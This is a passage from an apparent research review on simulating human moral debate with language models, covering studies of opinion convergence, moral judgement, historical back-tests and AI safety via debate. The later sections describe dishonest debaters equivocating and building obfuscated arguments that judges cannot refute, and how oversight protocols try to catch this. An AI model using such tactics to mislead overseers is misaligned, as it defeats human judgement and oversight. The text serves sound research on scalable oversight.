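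*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of actual conversations, found somewhat different results. The researchers put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four to discuss controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified". Each person chatted for four minutes with each of the others, and privately rated their opinion on a six-point scale before and after. The researchers then replaced every participant with an agent given that person's demographics, initial opinion and reasons for it.

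The simulated groups converged too much. Among real people, the spread of private opinions within a group (its standard deviation) fell by an average of 0.10 points. In groups simulated with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, it fell by 0.34. One real participant distrusted the big news organisations throughout, but the agent playing that person said it had changed its mind and ended fully convinced that those organisations were doing a good job.

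Chuang and colleagues link this to agents responding too strongly to their partners' opinions. That seems to contradict the finding that agents change their minds without partners, but the two may be compatible. If all agents drift towards the same endpoint, those with extreme views move furthest, and their partners usually hold less extreme views. The agents then appear to follow their partners even if they would have made the same move alone. Adding a sealed monologue to the experiment would show how much of the effect comes from the partners' influence.

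The researchers also trained the model further on what people in 565 of the groups had said, and tested it on the remaining 132. The spread of opinions then fell by 0.06, much closer to the human figure of 0.10. Two other small models improved as well, including on topics missing from their training data. The models still made errors predicting how individuals' opinions would change, especially when the agents responded to one another's simulated words rather than to a record of the real conversation.

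### Moral judgement

Language models can match people's moral judgements very closely when the cases are familiar. Earlier research found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and human ratings of 464 moral scenarios. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, argue that such results reflect similarity to text the models have already seen. They changed a few words in each of 30 of the scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot, then collected ratings from 374 people and four models.

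The models' ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.97 or more with the original wording, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 with the new wording. People approved of a campaign to free wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6 on a scale from −4 to 4) but not of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), while GPT-4o-mini rated both at about 3.8. On average, the rewording moved human ratings by 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.4.

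All four models are old, and newer ones may well distinguish "wrongfully" from "rightfully". But even if they do, success on familiar cases is weak evidence about very unfamiliar ones, such as a debate among people who have never known a world without AI-run cities.

Even on everyday dilemmas, models match people best where people agree. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from an online forum, with thousands of users' verdicts on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They reworded the dilemmas so that models would not recognise them, then asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human ones. The models did well where nearly all users agreed, but where users were evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the users' share by about 34 percentage points, often because the model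 kept giving the same answer.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82% of all the values in their explanations, compared with 35% for the top ten in human explanations. Telling the models which values people tend to raise on a given topic improved the match between their verdicts and human ones by 64%, so part of this gap is fixable.

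Other studies find the same pattern. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models resemble people in clear cases of organ allocation but diverge sharply in contested ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in dilemmas about self-driving cars, larger models share people's average preferences but apply them almost without exception. A simulator with this fault could pass on most randomly sampled sub-debates but fail on those that divide people, which may well be the pivotal ones.

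Group discussion also changes models' moral judgments in one of the ways it changes people's. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had copies of the same model discuss moral dilemmas in pairs or threes for six rounds, then rate how acceptable an action was from 1 to 7. They compared these ratings with those of copies that judged alone. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to help several others, all six models tested were more accepting of the harm after group discussion. Overall, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of about 1.8. There was no significant change when the harm was indirect.

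Earlier experiments found a similar shift in human groups. The closest human study traced it to greater sensitivity to consequences, but several of the models departed from that pattern. GPT-4.1's groups became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so had the better outcome, while Llama 3.3's groups became more accepting even of some actions with worse outcomes. A simulator could therefore get the direction of a group's shift right on one brief and wrong on another where the reasons for the shift matter. The discussion itself may also not have caused the models' shift, because the copies that judged alone did not first write six rounds of argument.

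Real people differ in how they reason about morality, and the same person may reason differently about different problems. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg described six stages of moral reasoning, from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through respect for law and social order (stage 4) to universal principles (stage 6). In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic moral dilemmas and had another model assign each answer to a stage. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% for human adults. Stage 4, the most common among adults, accounted for only 10%.

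The models also reasoned in much the same way whatever the dilemma. Every model scored above 0.90 on a measure of consistency across dilemmas, where 1 is perfect. Some models justified their choices with lofty principles but chose actions that fit a lower stage.

The prompts asked the models to answer directly, to reason step by step or to speak as a moral philosopher. None asked for the views of a devout grandmother or a soldier, so the study did not test whether the models could play those roles. It shows how simulated participants may argue when their roles are only loosely specified. If everyone in a debate, including the grandmother, argues from universal rights, objections based on scripture, loyalty or custom could easily be lost.

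### Agents built from long interviews

The best simulations come from giving the model much more information about real individuals. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also gave them surveys and experiments. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 is given each person's interview and survey answers in its prompt, then answers as that person on questions whose answers it has not seen.

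On the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, these agents chose the same answer as the real person 72.8% of the time. Agents given only demographic facts did so 60.4% of the time, hardly better than the 59.3% from always choosing the sample's most common answer. People who retook the survey two weeks later repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. The interviews and surveys therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the 59.3% baseline and people's own consistency.

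An earlier version of the study is often quoted as showing 85% accuracy. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the agents' accuracy as a percentage of how consistently people repeat their own answers. On the same scale, the current agents score about 92%, but always choosing the most common answer would score about 75%.

The richer agents were also less stereotyped. Simulated answers varied 70% as much as real ones when agents were given only demographics, and 87% as much when they were given interviews and surveys. In five psychology experiments, the sizes of the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones, but the typical simulated effect was still about five times too large.

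In games with real money, the agents also predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average choice would have, and they acted more like calculating profit-seekers than the participants did. Extra information narrowed the gaps in accuracy by education and income but slightly widened the gap by religious attendance, from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The study is good evidence that a simulator can reproduce opinions people already hold, which the first briefs of a reflection depend on. But *Identity from the Outside* points out that the study tests answers to questionnaires and set tasks, not conversation or change over time.

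### What better models could repair

Newer models are not reliably closer to people. In the Korean surveys, GPT-6-sol was about as far off as GPT-4.1-mini. Park and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o gave less uniform answers than Claude Opus 5.5 when both had only demographic facts. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on dilemmas that offered two opposed choices and two alternatives, one of them a compromise. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with people, GPT-5 scored 0.38 and GPT-4o 0.37 when giving advice, and 0.34 and 0.39 when choosing how to act. When people took one of the opposed sides, GPT-5 picked one of the alternatives at least half the time. Simulated participants that did the same might settle a religious dispute that real believers would continue.

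Switching reasoning on may not help much either. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five recent models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off and then on. Only 1 to 9% of the verdicts changed, although the reasoning was brief and no humans took part. In Wali and Tayyab's test, asking Gemini to reason step by step stopped its personas from moving in the wrong direction, but they still moved nearly six times as far as real people.

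Training on human behaviour looks more promising. Park and colleagues trained an open-weight model on other participants' interviews and answers, and it scored 75.2% on the social survey, higher than Claude Opus 5.5 without such training. Together with the results from *DEBATE*, this suggests that developers can correct at least some of the uniformity and excessive agreement. But such training doesn't always help. Schröder and colleagues also tested CENTAUR, a model trained on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments, and it did no better on the reworded scenarios than the model it was built from.

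Some problems would remain even with a much better model, because they come from how people build and test the simulation. Testers would still need sealed monologues, since a verdict can match a human panel's without having come from the simulated debate. Operators would still have to decide what each brief repeats from earlier debates, and whether to record the most likely verdict or draw one at random, weighted by probability.

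The most successful methods also depend on data from real people. Schröder and colleagues cite the objection that psychologists have to check simulated participants against human data, so they might as well use the human data. Operators of a long reflection could interview a thousand people today and use the transcripts for the first simulated decades, but the participants of the 140th year have not been born, so the simulator would have to invent their life stories. In the Korean study, invented life stories made the answers no more accurate than four demographic facts did.

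## Testing simulators on moral change that has already happened

Nobody can interview people from the simulated 140th year, but testers can check a simulator against moral change that has already happened. This back-test is the only comparison with real people that spans generations. Testers choose a cut-off date, give the simulator only what people had written by then, and let it simulate the following decades of debate. They then compare the simulated participants' final views with what people really came to believe. For a 1930 cut-off, the comparison could be Americans surveyed in 2024, since almost none of them were alive in 1930 and many hold moral views that were rare then.

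The parts of such a test exist separately. Some researchers have trained models only on old text, others have built prediction tasks from centuries of dated documents, and others have asked models to forecast survey answers. None of these projects simulated decades of debate.

### Models that have read only old text

A modern language model has been trained on text that records how history turned out. If testers tell it to speak as a Virginian of 1850, its prediction that slavery will end may be recalled from that text, a problem called lookahead bias. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make its output match the period's style. Further training on old text produced output that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell the difference.

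Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. The largest described so far is Talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). TypewriterLM's training text stops at 1913 (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*). The University of Zurich's Ranke-4B is a family of smaller models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946. According to Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, the Zurich team and colleagues in Mannheim want to use such models to reconstruct what people in the past believed and to forecast elections.

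So far, researchers have mostly tested whether these models respect their cut-offs. Levine and colleagues measured how well Talkie predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Descriptions of events after 1930 were harder for it to predict, especially those from the 1950s and 1960s, and then the difficulty levelled off. One would hope for this pattern in a model that was not trained on text about those decades, but it is not evidence of moral foresight. Talkie's predictions about the world after 1930 are not encouraging either. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) reports that its answers called a second world war unlikely and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

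The models are also weak. Luo and colleagues asked them about 1,744 events from 1700 onwards. For events before its cut-off, Talkie gave the right year and some correct further information 34.5% of the time, and TypewriterLM did so at most 6.2% of the time. If a simulation built on either model failed a back-test, testers could not easily tell whether moral change is unpredictable or the model is too weak.

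### Nine centuries of dated text

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) cover a much longer period in *ProgressGym*. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained models to stand in for the people of each century from the 13th to the 21st. They use a questionnaire to score each model's values on 19 dimensions, such as loyalty and the rule against deceiving people. The tasks include PG-Follow, in which an AI system has to keep up with these values as they change, and PG-Predict, in which it has to come close to the values of later centuries.

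The simplest method trains the system to match the latest century's answers, which amounts to predicting no change. The alternatives extend past answers along a straight line or a curve and train the system on the result. The researchers tried each method with two standard ways of training a model on preferences. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on them directly, while reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first builds a separate model to score answers. A perfect PG-Predict score is 45, and these are the better of the two scores for each method:

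| Forecast of future values | With DPO | With RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Straight line | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Curve | 30.1 | 29.5 |

Extrapolation helped with RLHF and slightly hurt with DPO, but predicting no change scored best overall. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory.

The stand-ins for past people have a more basic problem. All of them began as Llama 3, a modern model already trained on text about later centuries, and another modern model cleaned the old documents and put them into modern English. The 13th-century model and the 21st-century one may have similar values partly because they have the same origin. Qiu and colleagues accept that the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values.

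### A worked test: same-sex relationships

Repeated surveys record what people answered, so they are a better standard for scoring simulators. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) tested GPT-4o on answers that the General Social Survey collected between April and December 2024, after the model's training data ended in October 2023.

The prompt described GPT-4o as a social scientist in 2021 and listed the share of Americans who said that same-sex relations were not wrong: 11% in 1973, 13% in 1990, 29% in 2000, 42% in 2010, 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. GPT-4o's forecast for 2024 was 69%, with a 90% confidence interval of 66 to 72%. The real figure was about 55%.

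The same six numbers are enough to work out some simple baselines:

| Forecast for 2024 | Predicted | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14 points |
| Straight line through the last two surveys | 67% | 12 points |
| No change since 2021 | 62% | 7 points |
| Straight line fitted to all six surveys | 61% | 6 points |

The line fitted to all six surveys did best, but only by luck. Acceptance had risen faster in recent years, so the line ran below the latest figures and was closer when acceptance fell. GPT-4o did worst because it continued the recent rise.

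Part of the fall may come from a change in how the survey was done. Interviewers asked the questions face to face until 2020, but by 2024 most people answered online, where they may be franker about views they expect others to dislike. Separate polling suggests some of the reversal is real. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who call same-sex relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and has stayed near that level.

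A miss on one question could be bad luck, so the average error over many questions is more informative. *Simulating Values*, a book chapter on the same research, reports that GPT-4o's forecasts for 17 questions missed by 4.8 points on average, compared with 7.2 for straight-line extrapolation. The chapter doesn't report the average error for predicting no change, a baseline that is hard to beat over three years. On six of the questions, including this one, opinion moved by an average of only 3.3 points between 2021 and 2024.

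Ghenis also tested a longer period by giving an older model, GPT-3.5, survey results up to 2010 and asking it to predict the 2024 results. Its average error on 16 questions was 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. But its training data ran until September 2021, so even though the prompt stopped at 2010, that data may well have included information about opinion in 11 of the 14 forecast years.

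These are forecasts by a single model, with no simulated people arguing. A simulation of the debate should have to beat the same model's direct forecast as well as the no-change and trend baselines. Otherwise, simulating the debate may add nothing to the prediction the model would have made anyway.

### Leaks from the future

Training only on old text is meant to prevent this kind of leak, but some later information still gets in. An early version of Talkie could list New Deal laws from after its cut-off, and the larger version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a library record. The library had dated a long-running series by its first volume, so later volumes passed a filter with a 1913 cut-off.

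Modern influence can also enter when a model trained on old text is taught to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge Talkie's answers during training, and used conversations with another modern model for a final round of training. They accept that this makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers made from words in the historical source passage, plus common function words, but modern models still helped to write the questions and choose the examples.

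Luo and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of later events had leaked into any of the old-text models they tested. This is only partly reassuring for a moral back-test, because they also point out that leaked social values are much harder to detect than leaked events. Testers can check for knowledge of an event by asking a model about it, as with the Civil Rights Act. But if a model trained on pre-1914 text simulates participants who come to accept racial equality, the participants may have reasoned their way there, or the model may have absorbed the idea from a 1960s book that slipped into its training data.

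Testers can check whether later information has leaked into a simulator by adding questions that moral reasoning can't answer, such as the names of later presidents. Correct answers to these would cast doubt on the simulator's other results. The only complete remedy is to publish a forecast before the answers exist, and then wait. That works for the next survey, but testers would have to wait generations to check a forecast of longer-term moral change.

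### One history, chosen with hindsight

If a simulator runs 100 histories from 1946, perhaps only 30 will end with most Americans accepting same-sex relationships by 2024. Most Americans did accept them by then, but that doesn't show that 30 was too low, because history ran only once and moral change may be path-dependent.

With a larger set of questions, we can check whether about 30% of the outcomes to which the simulator gave a 30% chance actually happened. But fifty survey questions amount to fewer than fifty independent tests, because one cultural shift can change many answers together. Other countries provide more cases. *Global directions of change in moral norms* identified 18 suitable moral questions in one group of international surveys and 15 in another, each asked at least twice. These cases aren't fully independent either, because countries influence one another.

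The choice of questions can make a test too easy. Abolition, votes for women and same-sex marriage all happened, and most testers approve of them. A simulator that always gave the respectable modern answer would pass on all three. A fair test also needs causes that later lost support. In 1930, when Talkie's training data ends, Prohibition was in force in the United States and many educated people supported eugenics. Testers could list the moral questions people were arguing about at the cut-off date, without considering how each one turned out, and pick from the list at random.

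### Missing voices, power and argument

Surviving text is a poor sample of what people in the past believed. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and its sources are mainly American and British. People who could not write, or whose writing nobody kept, barely appear. A simulated public built from such books may resemble published writers in 1913 more than the population. Adding more letters, newspapers and court records would help, but opinions that nobody wrote down would still be missing.

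Outcomes from before modern polling began in the 1930s are also hard to measure. A test on slavery would have to infer public opinion from petitions, votes and laws. A cut-off of 1946 is more practical, because testers could compare the simulation with the General Social Survey from 1972 onwards.

It is also unclear whether argument changed people's minds. Slavery ended in Haiti through revolution and in the United States through civil war. A simulator of peaceful debate between planters and abolitionists might never reach abolition, or reach it much too early, and still simulate that debate accurately. Testers could supply the wars, laws and economic conditions as news and check whether the simulated participants' opinions respond as real people's did, although news of an abolition law reveals much of the answer.

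Research on recent opinion suggests that argument does matter. According to the moral argument theory, as described in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, people across the political spectrum accept arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty, while arguments about purity or authority mainly move conservatives. An opinion has an argument advantage if the widely accepted kinds of argument support it better than they support the opposite opinion. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and trends in support for 35 moral policies.

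The causation could partly run the other way, with arguments sounding better once their side has won. A forecast is less open to that objection. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) used argument advantage to predict changes between 2018 and 2020 before the new survey data came out. The predicted direction was right in about two thirds of cases, which is better than chance but leaves plenty of room for other influences, such as events, money and power.

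### From real history to better conditions

A good result over several decades would still help with the problem of depth, which panels of living people cannot solve. A slant of one percentage point per five-year step, too small for the panels to detect, would grow to about 16 points between 1946 and 2024. If it ran in the same direction on many questions, a back-test should reveal it.

The result would not apply directly to the simulator that runs the reflection, though. That simulator will have been trained on text up to the present, so testers can't back-test it. They have to train another model on only old text and test that. If that model does well, the result would support the method of building simulators, assuming the method works at least as well with modern text and a much more capable model.

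Past moral change also happened under conditions such as censorship, war and very unequal schooling, and a simulator has to reproduce their effects to pass a back-test. The operators of a long reflection would then remove these conditions and ask what people would conclude with peace, time and balanced evidence. Human panels can test the effect of better conditions over a few days, and back-tests can cover generations under ordinary conditions. No human evidence covers generations under better conditions, so trusting the forward simulation requires assuming that a simulator that does well on both kinds of test will also do well in that case.

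New moral concepts are a further difficulty because, as Qiu and colleagues note, they seem to be a primary force in moral progress and are much harder to predict than the growth of existing ideas. In 1930, for example, nobody had coined the word "genocide". If participants simulated from Talkie's reading developed a similar concept, and leaks could not explain it, that would be better evidence for a long reflection than a close match on a survey question. People living under AI rule would presumably need concepts that nobody has yet.

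If a simulator can't beat the no-change forecast over 78 years, people have little reason to believe its account of the next 300. If it clearly beats that forecast on randomly chosen questions in several countries, it deserves some trust about the first few decades of the reflection, and less about each century after that.

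## Cross-examination by opposing AI debaters

Random sampling is a poor way to find one decisive error among 59,049 sub-debates. Someone who knew where the error was could test only that sub-debate. No person could read the whole record to find the error, but an AI system could. Developers could reward the system for showing that the conclusion is wrong.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum contest of this kind for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two AI systems give their answers and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving et al. accept that only experiments can show where that holds.

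### Ten choices from the conclusion to one sub-debate

In the invented case, a defender would argue that real people would reach the simulated conclusion, and a challenger would argue that they would not. Assume that every claim needs all three of its subclaims. The debate could then go as follows:

1. The defender states that the conclusion is right and that its three subclaims hold.
2. The challenger picks the subclaim it considers false, for example that a handover would not wrong the people who lose control.
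3. The defender supports that subclaim with three more, and the challenger picks again.
4. After ten choices, the two sides disagree about a single sub-debate. Testers give its brief to human panels, whose verdict decides who wins.

If the conclusion is false, then at every level at least one subclaim is false, so a challenger that can recognise false subclaims always has a winning choice. If the conclusion is true, every path leads to a sub-debate that the panels would confirm. The method also works when a claim needs only two of its three subclaims to be true. A false claim then has at most one true subclaim, so a defender that presents two or three as true must be wrong about at least one.

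People therefore judge only one path through the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this with the game of Go, where an amateur cannot tell whether a professional's opening move is good but can see who wins after a strong opponent has done everything possible to exploit it. The search also resembles refereed delegation, except that the two sides disagree about people rather than about what a program computed, so a rerun could not settle the dispute.

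In the mathematical version of debate, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who can do only fast calculations will reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the number of steps the judge needs to look at grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

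The debaters can also quote parts of the record that the judge has not read. Irving and colleagues warn that this works only if the quotations can't be false. The operator's cryptographic commitment meets this condition, because anyone can check a quoted transcript against the published root.

### Questioning earlier copies of a debater

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of debate at OpenAI with people in every role. The debaters argued about tricky physics puzzles that they understood and the judges did not, and one debater defended a wrong answer. The goal was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early, free-form debates were unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and drew attention away from the weak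 parts of their case.

Making the debaters settle on one disputed claim per round helped, but it exposed a problem with ambiguous words. In one puzzle about an iceberg in a tub, with an air bubble inside the ice, a dishonest debater argued that the iceberg displaces more water when the air escapes, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow. If it means the ice and the air, the displacement does not increase. The debater could switch to whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

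A simulated reflection gives a defender many chances to change what a word means partway through an argument. A defender might argue that AI systems have run cities well for decades, and that people have no good reason to object to a system that runs cities well. The defender can say that "well" means incomes rose if the challenger disputes the first claim, then say that it means residents prospered and could still vote the system out if the challenger disputes the second.

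The remedy is cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of each debater when it makes a statement. Its opponent can later question that copy, which has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack. For example, the opponent could ask whether "well" includes being able to vote the system out. It then attacks the first step of the argument if the copy answers yes, or the second step if the copy answers no. If copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. A debater therefore has to settle the details of its argument at the start.

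Because the human debaters could not be copied as easily as AI systems, one proposal used teams of two, with one partner waiting outside the room to answer questions without having heard the later debate. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose answers may need exponentially long proofs. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several practical examples but did not report a success rate.

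Their rules also let debaters object to an argument's structure as well as to particular claims, so a challenger can raise questions that the simulation left out. Random sampling can't reveal such omissions.

### Errors that neither side can find

All of this assumes that the challenger can recognise a false subclaim. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often produce what they called an obfuscated argument, which both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the error.

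For example, a dishonest defender could claim that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but there is no known fast way to find the two factors. The defender splits the smaller numbers into three ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the challenger can't tell which. If it picks a range with no factor, the defender splits that range again, and so on until the judge can check what is left. The judge finds no factor there, so the defender wins.

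Judges can't simply distrust long arguments that the other side says contain a hidden error, because a dishonest challenger can say the same about an honest argument. Every step that the judge checks in an honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in a dishonest one. A judge might learn that factoring is unusually hard and discount the argument about primes, but Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments with no such giveaway for all the physics puzzles they had been studying.

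Their recipe starts with an answer that may be wrong. The debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim holds and supports the answer. After repeating this enough times, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

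A simulated reflection could become an obfuscated argument without anyone intending it. Both debaters might have learned enough about people to be almost sure that a real population would reject AI succession, yet be unable to identify the sub-debate where the simulated population went wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can verify an argument only if the argument is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to fail only if it has many flaws.

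### Probabilities instead of accusations

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the error. The original proof had a mistake in one definition, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrected that July. A prover defends its answer, and an estimator only assigns probabilities:

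1. The prover states whether the conclusion is true or false. The estimator gives the probability that it is true, and the prover receives a small initial reward to the extent that the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
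4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the claim above. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses. The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the prover's.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the next round starts from step 2 with higher stakes.
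6. At the bottom, a human verdict replaces the implied probability.

Step 4 forces the estimator to be consistent. If it gives a claim 60% and then gives each of three independent and necessary subclaims 95%, the subclaims imply about 86% for the claim. A prover that called 60% too low gains the difference of 26 percentage points, multiplied by the stake for that round. The estimator therefore has to deny a subclaim too if it denies the claim.

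An obfuscated argument no longer gives a debater an advantage. For example, every claim might depend on all three of its subclaims, with exactly one of the 59,049 sub-debates at the bottom false and neither side knowing which. The estimator assigns the conclusion a probability of 0% and each of its three subclaims a 1 in 3 chance of being the false one. If it continues in this way, each sub-debate at the bottom has a 1 in 59,049 chance of being false.

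The prover picks a sub-debate and claims that the estimator's figure of 99.998% is too low. The prover is almost certainly right, but gains only 1/59,049 of the stake. If it has picked the false sub-debate, it loses nearly the whole stake. On average it gains nothing. It also received no initial reward, because the estimator disagreed with it, so it has earned nothing by lying even though nobody found the error.

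Completeness, one of the protocol's two guarantees, means that an honest prover does well whatever the estimator does, provided the prover can answer every subclaim it uses and the argument is stable. Stability, written ρ (rho), measures how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the claim. If the estimator underrates a true conclusion by 10 percentage points, it can stay consistent only by misjudging at least one subclaim by 10/ρ points. The prover picks the subclaim the estimator has most wrong. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so the estimator loses at least as much on the smaller error, and the human verdict eventually exposes it. For a tree of depth *d*, the honest prover can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) of the final stake.

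Soundness means that a dishonest prover gets a low payoff. Whatever strategy the prover uses, some estimator can limit the prover's average payoff to the honest payoff times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small allowance η (eta). A prover that always lies therefore averages at most η. This holds even for unstable arguments whose subclaims nobody can answer, so the protocol rejects correct but unstable arguments as well as false ones.

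The soundness guarantee is weaker for a simulated reflection than for ordinary AI training. It applies on average over many questions, whereas humanity might decide on succession only once. The proof also shows that a good estimator exists but gives no usable way to find it, because the construction requires the true answers.

### Calculating stability

An argument is ρ-stable at a claim if, whenever the verdict on each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict on the claim is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors coincide. Lower values of ρ are better.

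If a claim needs three subclaims and all of them are true, the worst case is that the errors never coincide. Each error then reverses the claim, with a total probability of 3ε, so ρ is 3. If any two of the three are enough, reversing the claim takes two errors at once. In the worst case, each of the three pairs of errors has probability ε/2. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so it is wrong with probability ε, and the claim is wrong with probability 1.5ε, which makes ρ 1.5. If two are enough but only two are true, an error in either true subclaim reverses the claim, and ρ is 2.

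These differences compound over ten levels. The honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/3¹¹ of the final stake if every claim needs all three subclaims, and 1/1.5¹¹, which is 2,048 times as large, if all three are true and any two are enough. To make lying clearly worse than honesty, the allowance η must be smaller than the honest payoff, and the limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove on the estimator's computation grows with 1/η². That limit is therefore about 4 million times higher for the less stable argument, in which every claim needs all three subclaims.

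*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the reliance on averages. In its protocol, the challenger may object that the defender's argument is too sensitive, meaning that ρ exceeds an agreed limit. If the objection is correct, the defender loses. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim to pursue, at random if it doesn't know where the error is. With the right probabilities, it picks a false one at least 1/ρ of the time. The guarantee applies to every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

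| What each true claim rests on | ρ | Honest prover's payoff (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Chance that one debate exposes a false conclusion (Li and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three true subclaims, all necessary | 3 | 1/177,147 | 1 in 59,049 |
| Two true subclaims and one false, any two enough | 2 | 1/2,048 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Three true subclaims, any two enough | 1.5 | about 1/86 | about 1 in 58 |

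The last column shows that in the first and third rows, the challenger does no better than picking at random from all 59,049 sub-debates, which contain at least one false verdict in the first case and 1,024 in the third. In the second row it does about 58 times better, but only by ignoring verdicts that can't affect the conclusion, and testers with a list of pivotal sub-debates could do that too. An opponent's real advantage comes from having some idea where the error is. Li and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions about how human judgments are structured, no protocol can find the flaw with fewer than roughly ρ^*d* human judgments, so this limit is not a fault of their design.

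### Which kind of argument a philosophical debate is

The top of the invented tree is fragile, because the argument for its conclusion fails if any one of the three subclaims is false. If a handover would wrong the people who lose control, for example, the other two subclaims do not make the handover acceptable. Many philosophical arguments also depend on every one of their premises.

Other parts of the tree may be more like a body of evidence. For example, the claim that AI systems decide better than people could be settled by a majority of 99 sub-debates, each about a different city. If 66 support the claim, it would take 17 errors to reverse it, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. By comparison, a tree with three subclaims per claim needs four levels to cover nearly as many sub-debates, and would multiply errors by 3⁴ = 81 if every subclaim were necessary. But if only 50 of the 99 sub-debates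 support the claim, one error would reverse it and ρ is 50.

A mixed argument can still be manageable. If the top two levels need all their subclaims, and the other eight have three true subclaims of which any two suffice, errors grow by a factor of at most 3² × 1.5⁸, or about 231. Over 300 debates, a challenger with no idea where the error was would have about a 73% chance of exposing a false conclusion. If all ten levels needed every subclaim, the chance would be 0.5%.

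Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that arguments fall into two groups. Computers could check those that depend precisely on every step, such as mathematical proofs, and debate could handle those that combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. Philosophy fits this division badly because its arguments often depend on every premise, but no program can verify a premise such as "a generation may not bind its descendants". Barnes and Christiano found that even honest arguments about physics often needed the judge to be at least 99% confident about a single step. Human panels that agree only 80% of the time are unlikely to provide that confidence on a moral question.

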